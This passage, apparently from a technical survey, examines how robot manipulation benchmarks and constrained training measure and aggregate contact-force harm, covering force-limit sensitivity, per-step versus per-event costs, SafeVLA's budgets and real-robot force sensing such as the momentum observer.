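They say that the anchors do not mark equal amounts of harm. Measuring both quantities on one scale of how far the robot went past each rule helps to find the worst violation in a recording. But the scale does not justify accepting a 300-newton blow to avoid a 9-millimetre nudge, which a policy trained to lower its VSI would do because the blow scores 0.5 and the nudge 0.8.

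Comparing different kinds of harm on one scale requires a common measure, such as expected replacement cost. Suppose a 400-newton landing cracks a £5 plate one time in four, while a 10-millimetre nudge topples a £5 glass one time in a hundred. The expected losses are £1.25 and 5 pence, so the landing is 25 times worse. Real probabilities would have to come from breakage tests on each kind of object. Until those exist, giving each rule its own budget avoids having to weigh one kind of harm against another during training, although someone still has to choose each budget.

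### How the force limit changes scores and rankings

Fan and colleagues rescored the same recordings with different limits. The table gives the average share of safe episodes and the average VSI across policies.

| Force limit | LIBERO, safe | LIBERO, VSI | RoboCasa-365, safe | RoboCasa-365, VSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 N | 60.9% | 0.270 | 26.3% | 0.541 |
| 200 N | 78.1% | 0.139 | 49.1% | 0.251 |
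| 500 N | 87.0% | 0.092 | 76.8% | 0.070 |

The same robot movements can thus count as safe in a quarter or three quarters of RoboCasa-365 episodes, depending on the limit. A graded score also depends on the limit, since the VSI on RoboCasa-365 falls by a factor of almost eight. The other limits matter less on average. Doubling the displacement limit to 10 millimetres raises LIBERO's safe share only to 80.3%, and doubling the tilt limit to 30 degrees raises it to 79.1%. The duration of the force matters more, since 64% of LIBERO's force violations disappeared when Fan and colleagues counted only those that lasted at least two control steps.

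A benchmark can still be useful if its ranking of policies holds. To test this, they used Kendall's τ_b, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. It averaged 0.84 across six moderate changes to the limits, and they conclude that the rankings survive. However, no score changed in 33 of the 90 comparisons behind that average. Fifteen of these involved the joint torque limit, which the policies never came near, and 18 involved the tilt limit, which doesn't apply in three of the five task groups. In the other 57 comparisons, τ_b averaged 0.75.

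Rankings by safe share were much less stable when the force limit changed. At 100 newtons τ_b was 0.55, so, ignoring ties, more than a fifth of all pairs of policies swapped places. At 500 newtons it was 0.68, and the top policy changed in all five groups of tasks, counting a new tie for first place as a change. The claim of stable rankings is therefore least secure for the force limit, where stability matters most because that limit has the weakest justification.

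Rankings by VSI changed somewhat less, with τ_b of 0.66 at 100 newtons and 0.77 at 500. This is the study's best evidence for grading violations by severity. A likely reason is that moving the limit past an episode's peak force of 205 newtons flips the binary verdict but barely changes the severity, which was already close to zero.

Small gaps between the policies also contribute. The three safest LIBERO policies were safe in 82.0%, 81.5% and 81.5% of 800 episodes each, so the first is ahead of the other two by four episodes. If a benchmark published the peak force of every episode, users could apply a limit suited to their own dishes and see whether the ranking changes.

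## Counting harm per step, per event and per episode

Peak force describes only the worst moment of an episode, not how many times the robot hit the shelf or how long it pressed on a bottle. Training and evaluation both need a rule for adding up harm over time, and the choice of rule can change the total by a factor of 100.

### Six totals from one episode

Let x_t be a measured signal at control step t and L its limit. Let v_t be 1 when x_t exceeds L and 0 otherwise, with v_0 = 0. If an episode has T steps of length Δt, six common totals are

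$$\begin{aligned}
\text{violating steps}&=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t & \text{separate events}&=\sum_{t=1}^{T} v_t\,(1-v_{t-1})\\
\text{any violation}&=\max_t v_t & \text{peak}&=\max_t x_t\\
\text{summed excess}&=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\ x_t-L) & \text{excess over time}&=\Delta t\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max(0,\ x_t-L)
\end{aligned}$$

The event formula adds 1 only at steps where a violation begins.

An example episode has 200 steps at 20 steps a second. At step 30 the gripper hits the shelf with 300 newtons, and the force is below the 200-newton limit at every other step. Halfway through, the forearm pushes a salt shaker 8 millimetres, past its 5-millimetre limit, and the shaker stays there for the last 100 steps.

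| Total | Blow to the shelf | Displaced shaker | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating steps | 1 | 100 | 101 |
| Separate events | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Any violation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Peak | 300 N | 8 mm | No common unit |
| Summed excess | 100 N | 300 mm | No common unit |
| Excess over time | 5 N·s | 15 mm·s | No common unit |

(The whole-episode step count adds the costs of the two rules. If both violations fell on the same step, that step would cost 2.)

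If the two rules share a budget, the counting method determines which violation training prioritizes removing. Counting by steps assigns pushing the shaker 100 times the cost of the blow, although the blow is more likely to have broken something. Counting by events assigns them equal costs. If the cost is 1 for any violation in the episode, the robot has incurred the full cost by step 30, so pushing the shaker afterwards adds nothing.

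The shaker's step count also depends on when the robot pushes it. The same 8-millimetre push would add a cost of 200 at the first step and 1 at the last. A policy can therefore lower its cost by pushing the shaker later or finishing sooner, neither of which protects the shaker. It can also lower the cost by pushing the shaker back, which is a sensible way to undo the harm to a shaker but not to an object that has already fallen over and cracked.

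A designer can avoid this by adding a cost only when the displacement reaches a new high. If M_t is the largest displacement so far and M_0 is zero, then

$$c_t=M_t-M_{t-1},\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t=M_T$$

The per-step costs add up to the peak, so a CMDP can use a maximum even though its formula sums costs. Each increase is also counted at the step where the object moved. However, the network predicting future cost needs the running maximum, M_t, as an input, because a second push adds no cost until the object has moved further than before.

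### Where one event ends and the next begins

The simple event formula counts every crossing of the limit. If an arm leans on a cupboard for two seconds with a force that hovers around the 200-newton limit, the reading could cross it 20 times in 40 steps. Designers can merge violations separated by a few steps, but merging those up to five steps apart would also combine two real blows a fifth of a second apart. Alternatively, they can use two limits, so that an event starts above 200 newtons and ends only when the force falls below 150.

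Events need to be counted separately for each pair of bodies. Otherwise, if an arm sweeps along a shelf and touches one glass after another with no gap in contact, the whole sweep counts as one event.

Event counts also favor staying in contact over letting go and touching the object again. Dragging a bottle for ten seconds counts as one event, while brushing it twice counts as two. Adding a cost for each second of contact removes most of this advantage.

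Shukla and colleagues use events to sort recordings rather than to compute a cost. For each attempt, their software lists events such as contact, grasp, drop, success and excessive collisions in the order they occurred. A clean pick must include contact, grasp and success, with no drop or excessive collisions. They used these lists to select demonstrations for imitation learning, and found that selecting for a behaviour made the trained policies more likely to show it. The lists also preserve the order of events, which is lost when events are added into a total.

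### How long violations last

The 100-to-1 ratio in the example is plausible. Fan and colleagues measured how long violations lasted across their 22,500 simulated episodes. For each rule, the table gives the median length of the longest unbroken violation among episodes that broke it, in control steps of 0.05 seconds. The percentages are the median share of the episode spent in violation.

| Violation | LIBERO | RoboCasa-365 |
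|---|---|---|
| Contact force above 200 N | 1 step (0.8%) | 4 steps (1.6%) |
| Bystander object moved more than 5 mm | 42 steps (31.1%) | 47 steps (19.6%) |
| Held object tilted more than 15° | 24 steps (7.1%) | 57 steps (17.0%) |
| Contact between parts of the arm | 20 steps (5.4%) | 8 steps (2.4%) |

With a cost of 1 per violating step, a typical displaced object would count as much as about 42 typical force violations in LIBERO and 12 in RoboCasa-365. Either giving each rule its own budget or counting events avoids this comparison.

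The short force violations could be real impacts or noise from the physics engine. Counting only those that last at least two consecutive control steps removed 64% of the force violations in LIBERO but only 30% in RoboCasa-365. Under this rule, the fifteen LIBERO policies with success rates above 90% were still unsafe in 10 to 22% of episodes, down from 18 to 28%.

The two-step rule, like Huang and colleagues' one-second tolerance for forbidden contact, can discard short, hard blows along with the noise. Fan and colleagues kept peak force as their official measure and used the duration rule as a sensitivity test, which seems right for a kitchen. They also found that force showed little gradual rise before it crossed the limit, so a stopping rule based on force alone would usually act too late to prevent the blow.

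### Accumulated force in Habitat 2.0 and ManiSkill-HAB

Some home-robot benchmarks add up the contact force over an episode. *Habitat 2.0* (Szot, Clegg and colleagues, 2021) set a picking task in which the robot failed if the accumulated contact force on it passed 5,000 newtons, a limit meant to prevent damage to the robot and its surroundings. An episode lasted up to 200 steps, at 30 steps a second.

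This limit permits a robot to press on a table with 25 newtons at every step, or to touch nothing except for one blow of 4,900 newtons. The limit still had some influence on behaviour. A policy with no cameras picked up the object in 78% of attempts in unfamiliar room layouts, apparently by moving slowly and feeling its way through the clutter. It exceeded the force limit twice as often as policies with cameras.

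Szot and colleagues also subtracted a force penalty from the reward at each step. As printed, their formula subtracts the larger of 0.001 per newton and 1, which would penalize even a robot that touches nothing. They probably meant the smaller of the two, which would cap the penalty at 1 for forces of 1,000 newtons or more, like the clipped costs used elsewhere.

In ManiSkill-HAB, Shukla and colleagues set a cumulative force limit for each type of subtask and kept 5,000 newtons for picking, but ManiSkill's standard control rate is 20 steps a second instead of 30, so fewer readings may go into the sum. If the robot pushes on a table with a steady 100 newtons for two seconds, the sum is 6,000 newtons at 30 readings a second and the attempt fails, while at 20 readings a second the sum is 4,000 newtons and the attempt can continue.

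Multiplying each reading by the time between readings removes this dependence. The push then has an impulse of 200 newton-seconds at either rate. If both benchmarks add one reading per control step, the 5,000-newton limit corresponds to about 167 newton-seconds in Habitat 2.0 and 250 in the newer ManiSkill-HAB, which therefore allows 50% more impulse under the same limit.

The conversion works well for steady pushes but less well for blows, because it assumes the force lasted the whole interval. The 300-newton blow in the example has an excess of 5 newton-seconds if it lasted a full control step, but only 0.2 if it lasted 2 milliseconds. Adding up the force at every physics step corrects this.

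### Control rate and discounting

Step counts change with the control rate too. At 50 control steps a second, the displaced shaker would add 250 to the step count instead of 100, so a budget chosen at 20 steps a second would need to be 2.5 times as large to permit the same behaviour. Event counts hardly change, as long as the designer sets any merging gap in milliseconds instead of steps.

Discounting adds another dependence on time. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost k steps into the episode has a weight of 0.99^k, which halves about every 69 steps. The shaker's 100 violating steps then add up to about 23. A blow 10 steps into the episode has a weight of 0.90, while one after 190 steps has a weight of 0.15. For a robot that puts glasses on shelves, this gives little weight to the riskiest moment, the landing, which comes near the end. Most training algorithms measure the discount from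 the current step when they update the policy, so the distortion mainly affects the total that they compare with the budget.

The half-life of 69 steps is 3.4 seconds at 20 steps per second but 1.4 seconds at 50. Keeping it at 3.4 seconds at the faster rate requires a discount factor of about 0.996.

### SafeVLA's five rules

*SafeVLA* is the best-known example of a VLA trained on a count of violations. Zhang and colleagues trained a mobile robot with an arm to find an object, pick one up, or do both, in episodes of at most 600 steps. They defined harm by five yes-or-no rules, which they call predicates, and their appendix gives the trigger for each.

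| Rule | What triggers a cost |
|---|---|
| Corner | The robot collides in a place where few nearby points on the map are reachable |
| Blind spot | The robot collides with something it saw earlier but can't see now |
| Fragile collection | The robot touches an object in a dense cluster, and the object's state changes |
| Critical point | An unstable object changes state, even if the robot never touched it |
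| Dangerous equipment | The robot touches a listed item, such as a handsaw, and its state changes |

To find unstable objects, the simulator gives every object a small push, runs the physics for a short time and marks any that move further than a threshold. It then restores the scene. None of the rules measures contact force. The appendix gives the thresholds only as symbols, so it doesn't specify how far an object has to move or how tight a corner has to be.

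Read literally, the rules don't cover a collision with a visible chair in the middle of a room unless the chair is unstable or part of a cluster. But in a later check, they covered every wall collision that a separate rule flagged, so the corner threshold is probably loose.

The corner and equipment rules look at one step at a time and add a cost of 1 at every violating step. The other three describe a sequence of steps and add 1 at the end of that sequence. If the robot bumps a table at step 40 and a knife falls off at step 43, the cost arrives at step 43, when the robot may already be backing away. Training then has to connect the cost to the earlier bump. Zhang and colleagues call this an initial choice and list better ways of assigning the cost as future work. (On a real robot, a slow detector can delay the signal further.)

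This scheme mixes step counts with event counts. A falling knife adds 1 in total, while driving into the same tight corner 60 times adds 60. The formal problem gives each rule its own budget, but the training equations sum the costs and use a single budget and multiplier, so frequent bumps can outweigh rare hazards.

The results suggest that this may have happened. The comparison policy, FLaRe, began from the same VLA but received further training for task success alone. Corners and blind spots made up 96% of its average cost of 12.0. Training with the budget reduced the total to 1.8 and the corner cost from 7.8 to 0.5, but the cost for dangerous equipment rose from 0.02 to 0.065. Zhang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across all five rules, which is true relative to the original VLA but not relative to FLaRe. With numbers this small, the increase could be due to chance.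 Even so, reducing corner collisions by seven steps per episode leaves little need to avoid the handsaw to meet a shared budget.

### A budget of 20% of the baseline

Zhang and colleagues set the budget at 20% of FLaRe's cost after training. For finding an object, FLaRe's cost was about 11.6, which gives a budget of 2.3. The constrained policy averaged 1.85 in testing. They also tried budgets of 10% and 50%. Stricter budgets gave lower costs, with perhaps a slight loss of success at 10%.

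With a relative budget, the designer doesn't have to choose an absolute number, but the permitted harm depends on how much harm another policy causes. If FLaRe had collided twice as often, the same rule would have allowed twice as many violations. On the task that combines finding and picking up, FLaRe's average cost in testing was 43.4, so a 20% budget would be 8.7. *SafeVLA* reports the constrained policy's cost on this task as 8.1 in one table and 9.0 in another, so it is unclear whether the policy would have met that budget.

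The units of the budget are also ambiguous. *SafeVLA* defines its constraint on discounted costs and uses a discount factor of 0.99, but it reports undiscounted costs and derives the budget from them. A robot that broke a rule at each of 600 steps would have an undiscounted cost of 600 and a discounted cost of just under 100. Comparing a discounted total with an undiscounted budget would make the constraint looser than it looks.

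The headline result is an 83.58% reduction in cost relative to FLaRe. This figure compares each method's total cost over three tasks, so the combined task, which makes up 69% of FLaRe's total, has the most influence on it. Averaging the three separate reductions gives 87%. The difference is small here, but a pooled figure could show a reduction even if the method increased cost on one task.

Other tests support the method more directly. Zhang and colleagues tried several fixed penalty weights besides the one in the main comparison, and every weight that met the cost limit had lower success than the adjustable multiplier. When they used the same method to train in simplified one-room scenes without the hazards, the cost in testing rose to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%. Meeting a budget in training also doesn't guarantee the same total elsewhere, since new colours on the walls, floors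 and other surfaces raised the cost on the combined task to 15.3.

### Long failures

Zhang and colleagues also gave the policies tasks that were practically impossible, with novel goals and unfamiliar instructions. The average cost on these tasks was 71.68 for FLaRe, 14.63 for the original VLA and 2.20 for the constrained policy.

Part of the gap between 71.68 and 2.20 comes from counting harm per step. FLaRe tended to collide repeatedly, and each new attempt to drive through the same obstacle can add 1 to the cost. A cost of 72 could mean 72 obstacles hit once or one obstacle hit 72 times. The constrained policy usually explored cautiously for a while and then mostly stopped moving, which is good behaviour when the task can't be done. The improvement is large enough to be convincing, but an event count would show how many different things each policy hit.

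Episode length also affects comparisons between success and failure. FLaRe's cost was higher in episodes that failed, with a correlation of −0.39 between cost and success. But failed episodes have more time to accumulate cost, because they can run to the 600-step limit while successful ones end as soon as the robot finishes. The correlation was −0.18 for the constrained policy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that this policy's safety is largely separate from its success, because the p-value of 0.014 was above their 1% threshold. It was below the more common 5% threshold, so a weaker link probably remains.

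Dividing the cost by the number of steps corrects for episode length but favours idle robots. One blow in 100 steps is a rate of 1%, but waiting for another 300 steps lowers it to 0.25%. For a household robot, a better measure would be the number of harmful events per completed task, including events in failed attempts. An owner is probably more interested in how many dishes the robot breaks for every hundred it puts away than in the percentage of steps in which it breaks one.

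### Stopping at the first violation

A benchmark can avoid adding up harm over many steps by ending the episode as soon as the robot breaks a rule. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this and records the episode as a failure, so success means reaching the goal without any violation. Depending on the task, the trigger can be contact between the robot and a protected object, contact between two named objects, or a gripper force above a set limit.

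Early termination caps the count at one event per episode. In the worked example, the episode would end with the blow at step 30, before the robot reached the shaker, and the step count would fall from 101 to 1 with no change in the policy. A budget chosen for full-length episodes would therefore be far too lenient for episodes that stop early. A robot that brushes one glass would also get the same score as one that would have gone on to knock everything off the shelf.

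If a collision ends the episode during training, a policy that can't complete the task may learn to crash early. Suppose the reward subtracts 0.1 for every step to encourage speed. A collision at step 30 of a 200-step episode then avoids up to 17 points of further penalties, so crashing can increase the total reward unless the collision penalty is larger than the penalties avoided.

Counting only safe successes prevents a policy from reaching the top of the ranking by completing tasks dangerously. But safety can change without much change in a single rate. When Cui and colleagues moved the objects to new positions in one set of obstacle-avoidance tasks, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, while its collision rate more than doubled, from 2.7% to 6.3%. A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean dangerous behaviour either. On their hardest tasks involving a simulated hand holding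 an object, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of episodes and collided in 10.0%. Most of the remaining failures were presumably kinds they describe elsewhere, such as running out of time, getting stuck or reaching for the wrong object.

Cui and colleagues report the collision rate separately, which makes these cases visible. A simulator could also let the episode continue after the first violation and record the step at which it happened. That record would give both the strict success rate and the full extent of the harm. On a real robot, the arm should still stop at the first violation.

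## Measuring contact on a real robot

A real robot has to estimate contact from a few sensors in its wrist, joints, motors and fingers, each of which measures only some of the forces. In simulation, the physics engine can list every contact because it computes the forces itself.

### What each sensor registers

| Sensor | Where it sits | Contacts it registers | Contacts it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
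| Wrist force-torque sensor | Between the arm and the gripper | Any push on the gripper or the held object | Forearm and elbow contact, the squeeze between the fingers |
| Joint-torque sensors | In the joints, after the gears | Contact anywhere on the arm that tends to turn a joint | Forces that pass straight through the joint axes, the squeeze |
| Motor current | In the motor electronics | The same contacts, if they are strong enough to show above friction | Light contact |
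| Tactile fingertips | On the finger pads | Grip, slip and light touch | Everything away from the pads |
| Tactile skin | Over the links of the arm | Contact on the covered area, with its location | Contact through a held object |

Wrist sensors give the cleanest force readings. The datasheet for Bota Systems' *SensONE Force/Torque Sensor* lists a range of 500 newtons sideways and 1,200 along the sensor's axis, with 0.3 newtons of peak-to-peak noise at 100 readings a second. The sensor can take 800 or 1,000 readings a second, depending on the connection, and the version in Bota Systems' *SensONE Gen A Series Datasheet* (2026) can take 3,800. The smaller sensor in Bota Systems' *MiniONE Pro Datasheet* (2024) has 0.02 to 0.08 newtons of noise. Bota Systems measured the original SensONE's noise with no load in a stable environment, so readings will be noisier on a moving, vibrating arm.

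Sensors built into robot arms can be much coarser. Universal Robots' *UR5e Technical specification* lists a range of 50 newtons in each direction and an accuracy of 4 newtons for the force sensor at the end of the arm. For the smaller UR3e, Universal Robots' *Collective data sheet* (2023) lists a range of 30 newtons and an accuracy of 3.5 newtons. Neither sensor can therefore check the 200-newton limit that Fan and colleagues use in simulation.

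The Franka arm, which many of the simulated benchmarks model, measures contact with sensors in its joints instead. Franka Robotics' *Franka Research 3 Datasheet* (2026) lists a torque sensor in all seven joints, on the link side of the gears, where motor and gear friction doesn't affect the reading. According to the Technical University of Munich's *Fact sheet Franka Emika*, an earlier Franka arm outputs joint torques, estimated external torques and contact flags 1,000 times a second.

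*Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) simulates realistic errors for a similar arm using torque noise of up to ±0.3 newton-metres and a delay of 1 millisecond. At 60 centimetres from the joint, that much noise corresponds to a force of half a newton. Errors in the model of the arm and its payload usually matter more.

Motor current can be measured on almost any electric arm and is roughly proportional to the motor's torque, but friction makes contact hard to detect from it. With a 100:1 gearbox, a 10-newton push half a metre from the joint produces a torque of 5 newton-metres at the joint but only 0.05 at the motor, so a variation of 0.05 newton-metres in the motor's friction can hide it. Haddadin and colleagues rate simple limits on current, or on how fast it changes, as having low sensitivity. Comparing the current with a recording of the same movement avoids the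 friction problem, but it only works when the robot repeats that movement accurately, which a VLA rarely does.

Tactile sensors sit closest to the contact, so a fingertip sensor can register a gripper's squeeze on a glass, which a wrist sensor misses because the fingers' opposing forces cancel out. Many designs film the back of a soft pad with a small camera. At 30 frames a second, readings are 33 milliseconds apart, which is fast enough to follow a slow slip but not a 2-millisecond impact. Tactile skin over the whole arm would also locate a contact, but Haddadin and colleagues consider it more practical and reliable to detect collisions without extra tactile sensors.

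*Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026) describes a robot hand that registers contact when either its tactile sensors or an estimate from joint torques indicates it. The simulated version uses the physics engine's contact flags instead of tactile sensors. The torque estimate counts a finger as touching something only when the finger has almost stopped moving and is under load, so a light cup that slides away may not register until the tactile sensor responds.

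### Removing weight and acceleration

A wrist sensor measures the force needed to hold up and move everything beyond it, as well as any contact. Let **f**_sensor be the force that the arm exerts on the gripper, **b** the sensor's reading at zero load, m the mass beyond the sensor, **a** its acceleration and **g** the acceleration due to gravity. Newton's second law then gives the contact force:

$$\mathbf f_{\text{contact}}=m(\mathbf a-\mathbf g)-(\mathbf f_{\text{sensor}}-\mathbf b)$$

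If the robot picks up a 0.5-kilogram mug while the software is still set for an empty gripper, the force estimate is wrong by 4.9 newtons. Ignoring the acceleration of a 1-kilogram tool at 5 metres per second squared adds another 5 newtons of error. Together, these errors are small compared with a 200-newton limit, but they are about two thirds of the 15 newtons at which OopsieVerse's wineglass starts to take damage.

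The weight also twists the wrist, so the software needs the position of the object's centre of mass. The same mug held 20 centimetres from the sensor adds about 1 newton-metre of torque. A robot can weigh an object by holding it still after the lift. This doesn't work while the table carries part of the weight, and pouring changes the weight continuously.

Some SensONE models contain an accelerometer, which measures **a** − **g** directly. This helps with ordinary motion but may fail in a hard impact. Suppose the earlier 2-kilogram gripper stops from 0.5 metres per second in 2 milliseconds, with half of its mass beyond the sensor. The shelf pushes with 500 newtons, but the sensor registers only the 250 newtons that stop the other half. The software has to calculate the missing 250 newtons from the deceleration, which is about 25 g, but the accelerometer in Bota Systems' 2026 model measures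 only up to 16 g.

The same correction applies to sensors elsewhere in a robot. *Collision detection, isolation and identification for humanoids* corrects the readings of force-torque sensors inside a humanoid's structure for dynamic loads, then combines them with joint readings to estimate contact forces and locations.

### The momentum observer

Joint torques change whenever an arm lifts, accelerates or swings, so software has to separate these changes from contact. The equation of motion for a rigid arm is

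$$M(q)\ddot q+C(q,\dot q)\dot q+\tau_g(q)=\tau+\tau_{\text{ext}}$$

Here q contains the joint angles, and the dots denote their speeds and accelerations. M describes the arm's mass distribution, C accounts for forces caused by the joints' speeds, and τ_g is the torque needed to hold the arm against gravity. The sensors measure τ, the torque from the drives, while τ_ext, the torque from outside contact, is unknown.

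Solving this equation directly requires the joint accelerations. Most arms measure only position, and differentiating position twice amplifies the noise too much to be useful. The momentum observer avoids this by using the arm's momentum, p = M(q)q̇, which needs only speeds. Its rate of change is Mq̈ + Ṁq̇. With the standard form of C, Ṁ equals C + Cᵀ, so substituting the equation of motion gives

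$$\dot p=\tau+\tau_{\text{ext}}+C^{\top}\dot q-\tau_g$$

The robot can measure or calculate every term on the right except τ_ext. Any change in momentum that the motors, gravity and the arm's own motion don't explain must therefore come from outside. The observer accumulates this unexplained change in an estimate r:

$$r(t)=K\left[p(t)-p(0)-\int_0^t\left(\tau+C^{\top}\dot q-\tau_g+r\right)ds\right]$$

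K is a gain that the designer chooses for each joint. Differentiating r and substituting the expression for ṗ leaves

$$\dot r=K(\tau_{\text{ext}}-r)$$

The estimate r moves towards the true external torque at a rate of K times the gap between them, where K is the gain. If a constant torque starts suddenly, r reaches a fraction 1 − e^(−Kt) of it after time t. Raising K reduces the lag but lets through more noise. Haddadin and colleagues found in simulation that near-immediate detection requires a gain of at least 500 per second, but their real arms could use only 25 to 75 per second.

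The next table applies this formula to the two stops from the earlier example, which both have an impulse of 1.0 newton-second. The calculation assumes perfect sensors, a rigid arm and a known point of contact.

| Gain K | Time constant | Estimated peak of 500 N for 2 ms | Estimated peak of 50 N for 20 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 per second | 40 ms | 24 N | 20 N |
| 75 per second | 13 ms | 70 N | 39 N |
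| 500 per second | 2 ms | 316 N | 50 N |

At practical gains, the observer's estimate of a 500-newton blow stays well below a 200-newton limit. At the lowest gain, the estimate is almost the same as for a blow with a tenth of the force. The observer still preserves the impulse, because the area under r eventually equals the area under τ_ext. A cost based on impulse should therefore transfer to hardware better than one based on peak force. However, model errors also add to the area. If the estimate takes 0.2 seconds to settle and is wrong by 2 newtons throughout, the error adds 0.4 newton-seconds to a blow of 1.0 newton-seconds.

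Flexible joints add a further delay. Haddadin and colleagues drove a lightweight arm into the head of a crash-test dummy at 2 metres per second. The contact lasted about 10 milliseconds, but the estimated torque began to rise significantly only about 5 milliseconds after the contact force, because the arm's flexibility smoothed the impact before it reached the joint sensors. Detection was equally late. Duke University's *Robot hand* page lists a collision detection time below 2 milliseconds and a nominal reaction time below 50 milliseconds for the Franka Panda. Actual detection time depends on the impact and the detection threshold, and a reaction time near 50 milliseconds would be five times as long as the contact with the dummy.

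### Locating the contact and setting a threshold

A contact on the fourth link produces no torque at the fifth, sixth or seventh joint, so the last joint with a clear external torque usually identifies the link that was hit. Finding the exact spot is harder, because a torque of 10 newton-metres at a joint could come from 20 newtons applied half a metre away or 50 newtons applied 20 centimetres away.

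*Contact Sensing via Joint Torque Sensors and a Force/Torque Sensor* (2025), a paper on legged robots, describes a case with two joints in a plane. A single contact has three unknowns (two force components and a position), but the joint torque sensors provide only two measurements, so the method adds a force-torque sensor. Two simultaneous contacts are even harder to resolve, for example when a robot's elbow leans on a cupboard while its gripper sets down a glass.

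The estimated outside torque also includes all of the model's errors. *Collision detection and identification for a legged manipulator* (2022) splits the estimated force into collision and disturbance parts, and tries to remove the disturbance before reporting the force.

Haddadin and colleagues set a collision threshold by moving the robot without contact long enough to cover its normal motions. They record the largest false reading at each joint and add a small safety margin. This prevents most false alarms but can miss light contacts and delay the detection of soft ones. To catch sharp blows sooner, they suggest a second signal that filters out slow changes, since model errors tend to vary more slowly than impacts. The ordinary estimate can run alongside it to measure steady pushes.

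This procedure finds the smallest contact a robot can reliably distinguish from its own errors. The force that breaks a plate has to come from breakage tests. If those tests put the limit at 30 newtons, a designer using the UR5e's sensor should subtract 4 newtons for the sensor's error and another 4.9 if the object's weight is unknown but at most half a kilogram. That leaves a threshold of about 21 newtons before allowing for acceleration or delay.

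### What disappears from the simulator's record

Fan and colleagues worked out how a real robot could obtain each of the nine signals behind SafeVLA-Bench's eight rules. They grade three as directly available, five as needing recalibration, and one as needing an added sensor.

| Signal | Grade | Measurement on a real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper contact | Direct | Gripper status, or finger width with grip force |
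| Largest joint torque | Direct | Joint-torque sensors or motor current |
| Contact between parts of the arm | Direct | Joint angles and a model of the arm's shape |
| Force between arm and furniture | Recalibrate | Momentum observer and a model of the scene |
| Force between held object and furniture | Recalibrate | Wrist sensor, corrected for the object's weight |
| Largest force at any contact | Recalibrate, partial coverage | The larger of the arm and wrist estimates |
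| Tilt of the held object | Recalibrate | Wrist angle while the grasp is rigid, otherwise a camera |
| Height of the object above the table | Recalibrate | Gripper height while the object is held, otherwise a camera |
| Movement of bystander objects | Added sensor | Motion capture, markers or several cameras |

The grades describe how much work each measurement would take, and Fan and colleagues state that the grades are not evidence about hardware. Even the direct signals need some care. The 87-newton-metre torque limit has to change to suit the real arm. The self-collision calculation uses a stored model of the arm, so it can't include a loose cable unless someone adds the cable to the model.

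The simulator's separate forces for each pair of bodies are the hardest to recover on a real robot, because a wrist sensor or momentum observer gives only the combined effect of all contacts beyond a sensor or joint. If a held bottle presses on the shelf while a finger presses on the cabinet wall, the wrist sensor can't separate the two forces without more information. The proposed measurement for the largest contact force also excludes grip force, so a gripper could crush a glass without raising the arm or wrist estimate.

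A real robot can measure almost none of the contact between two scene objects. When the forearm pushes a bottle into a wineglass, the joints register the push on the bottle, but no sensor on the robot measures the force between the bottle and the glass. The simulator records both forces. Fan and colleagues suggest adding sensors to the objects or reporting the rule with reduced coverage. Sensors on the objects might be practical in a laboratory but not in someone's home.

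The robot's own sensors also don't show where bystander objects are. Cameras can track them, but checking a 5-millimetre limit on their movement requires tracking errors well below 5 millimetres, even when the arm blocks the view. Without that tracking, Fan and colleagues would drop the limit. Almost all the unsafe successes in their repeated runs of π0.5 broke this limit, so the policy would look much safer on hardware only because nobody had measured the movement.

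Fan and colleagues also warn that MuJoCo smooths brief impacts. The momentum observer smooths them differently, so a designer can't assume that 200 newtons in simulation corresponds to 200 newtons on the arm.

### The SO-101 pilot

Fan and colleagues tried the approach on an SO-101, a low-cost arm with five joints, a gripper and two cameras. They trained SmolVLA, a small VLA, on 200 demonstrations recorded on the same arm. They then ran it ten times on each of four tasks that involved picking up a package from among other household objects and putting it in a box.

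Only two of the eight rule families were usable. The arm has no torque or wrist sensors, and its motor load readings are uncalibrated, which ruled out the three force rules and the joint-torque rule. The tilt rule didn't apply because the packages were sealed, and nobody had validated a collision model for the arm. For the remaining two, one of the researchers watched the videos and judged whether a bystander object had visibly moved and whether the target had slipped or fallen too early.

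| Target | Successes | Bystander moved | Target slipped or fell early | Unsafe successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry jello | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Butter | 7 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Fruit punch | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Blue can | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 4 |
| All | 26 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 6 of 28 | 4 of 26 |

(The slip column includes only attempts in which the robot lifted the target.)

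In all four unsafe successes, the target slipped or dropped early but still ended up in the box. In one of them, the robot also moved a bystander object. The other four bystander movements happened in failed attempts.

The pilot shows that unsafe successes also happen on a real arm, but 4 cases in 26 are too few to estimate the rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval is about 6% to 34%). The sample covers one policy on one arm, and a single person labelled each video, so we don't know whether another viewer would agree. The labels are also coarser than the simulator's limits of 5 millimetres and 2 centimetres, and a hard blow that moved nothing would have counted as safe.

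### Force thresholds in real-robot learning

The real-robot safety tests in SafeVLA-Bench and OopsieVerse judged harm by eye, so neither shows how a policy behaves when a measured force is the cost. Zhang and colleagues describe force limits mainly as something a controller below the policy enforces. In the learning methods they review, the policy usually chooses a target position, force or stiffness instead of motor torques. A filter can then adjust the command just enough to keep the predicted force within a limit. Their examples include a written limit of 5 newtons on a cable, which software would have to translate into a formal constraint.

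A controller can also limit steady force without a sensor. The Franka Research 3 lets users set how strongly the arm resists being pushed off its target, from 10 to 3,000 newtons per metre. At 3,000, a target 1 centimetre inside a rigid table produces a steady push of about 30 newtons, so the controller can cap the push at that level by keeping the target within 1 centimetre of the arm's actual position. This limit doesn't apply to the force of the first impact, which depends mostly on the arm's speed and mass.

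The grasping system with tactile sensors instead uses its torque threshold to decide when to start lifting. The threshold helps the robot complete the task and stops the hand from closing indefinitely, but it is not directly related to the force that would damage the object.

Stopping the robot when the force reaches a threshold can protect an object during the attempt, unlike a penalty or a cost. It also changes what the robot can record.

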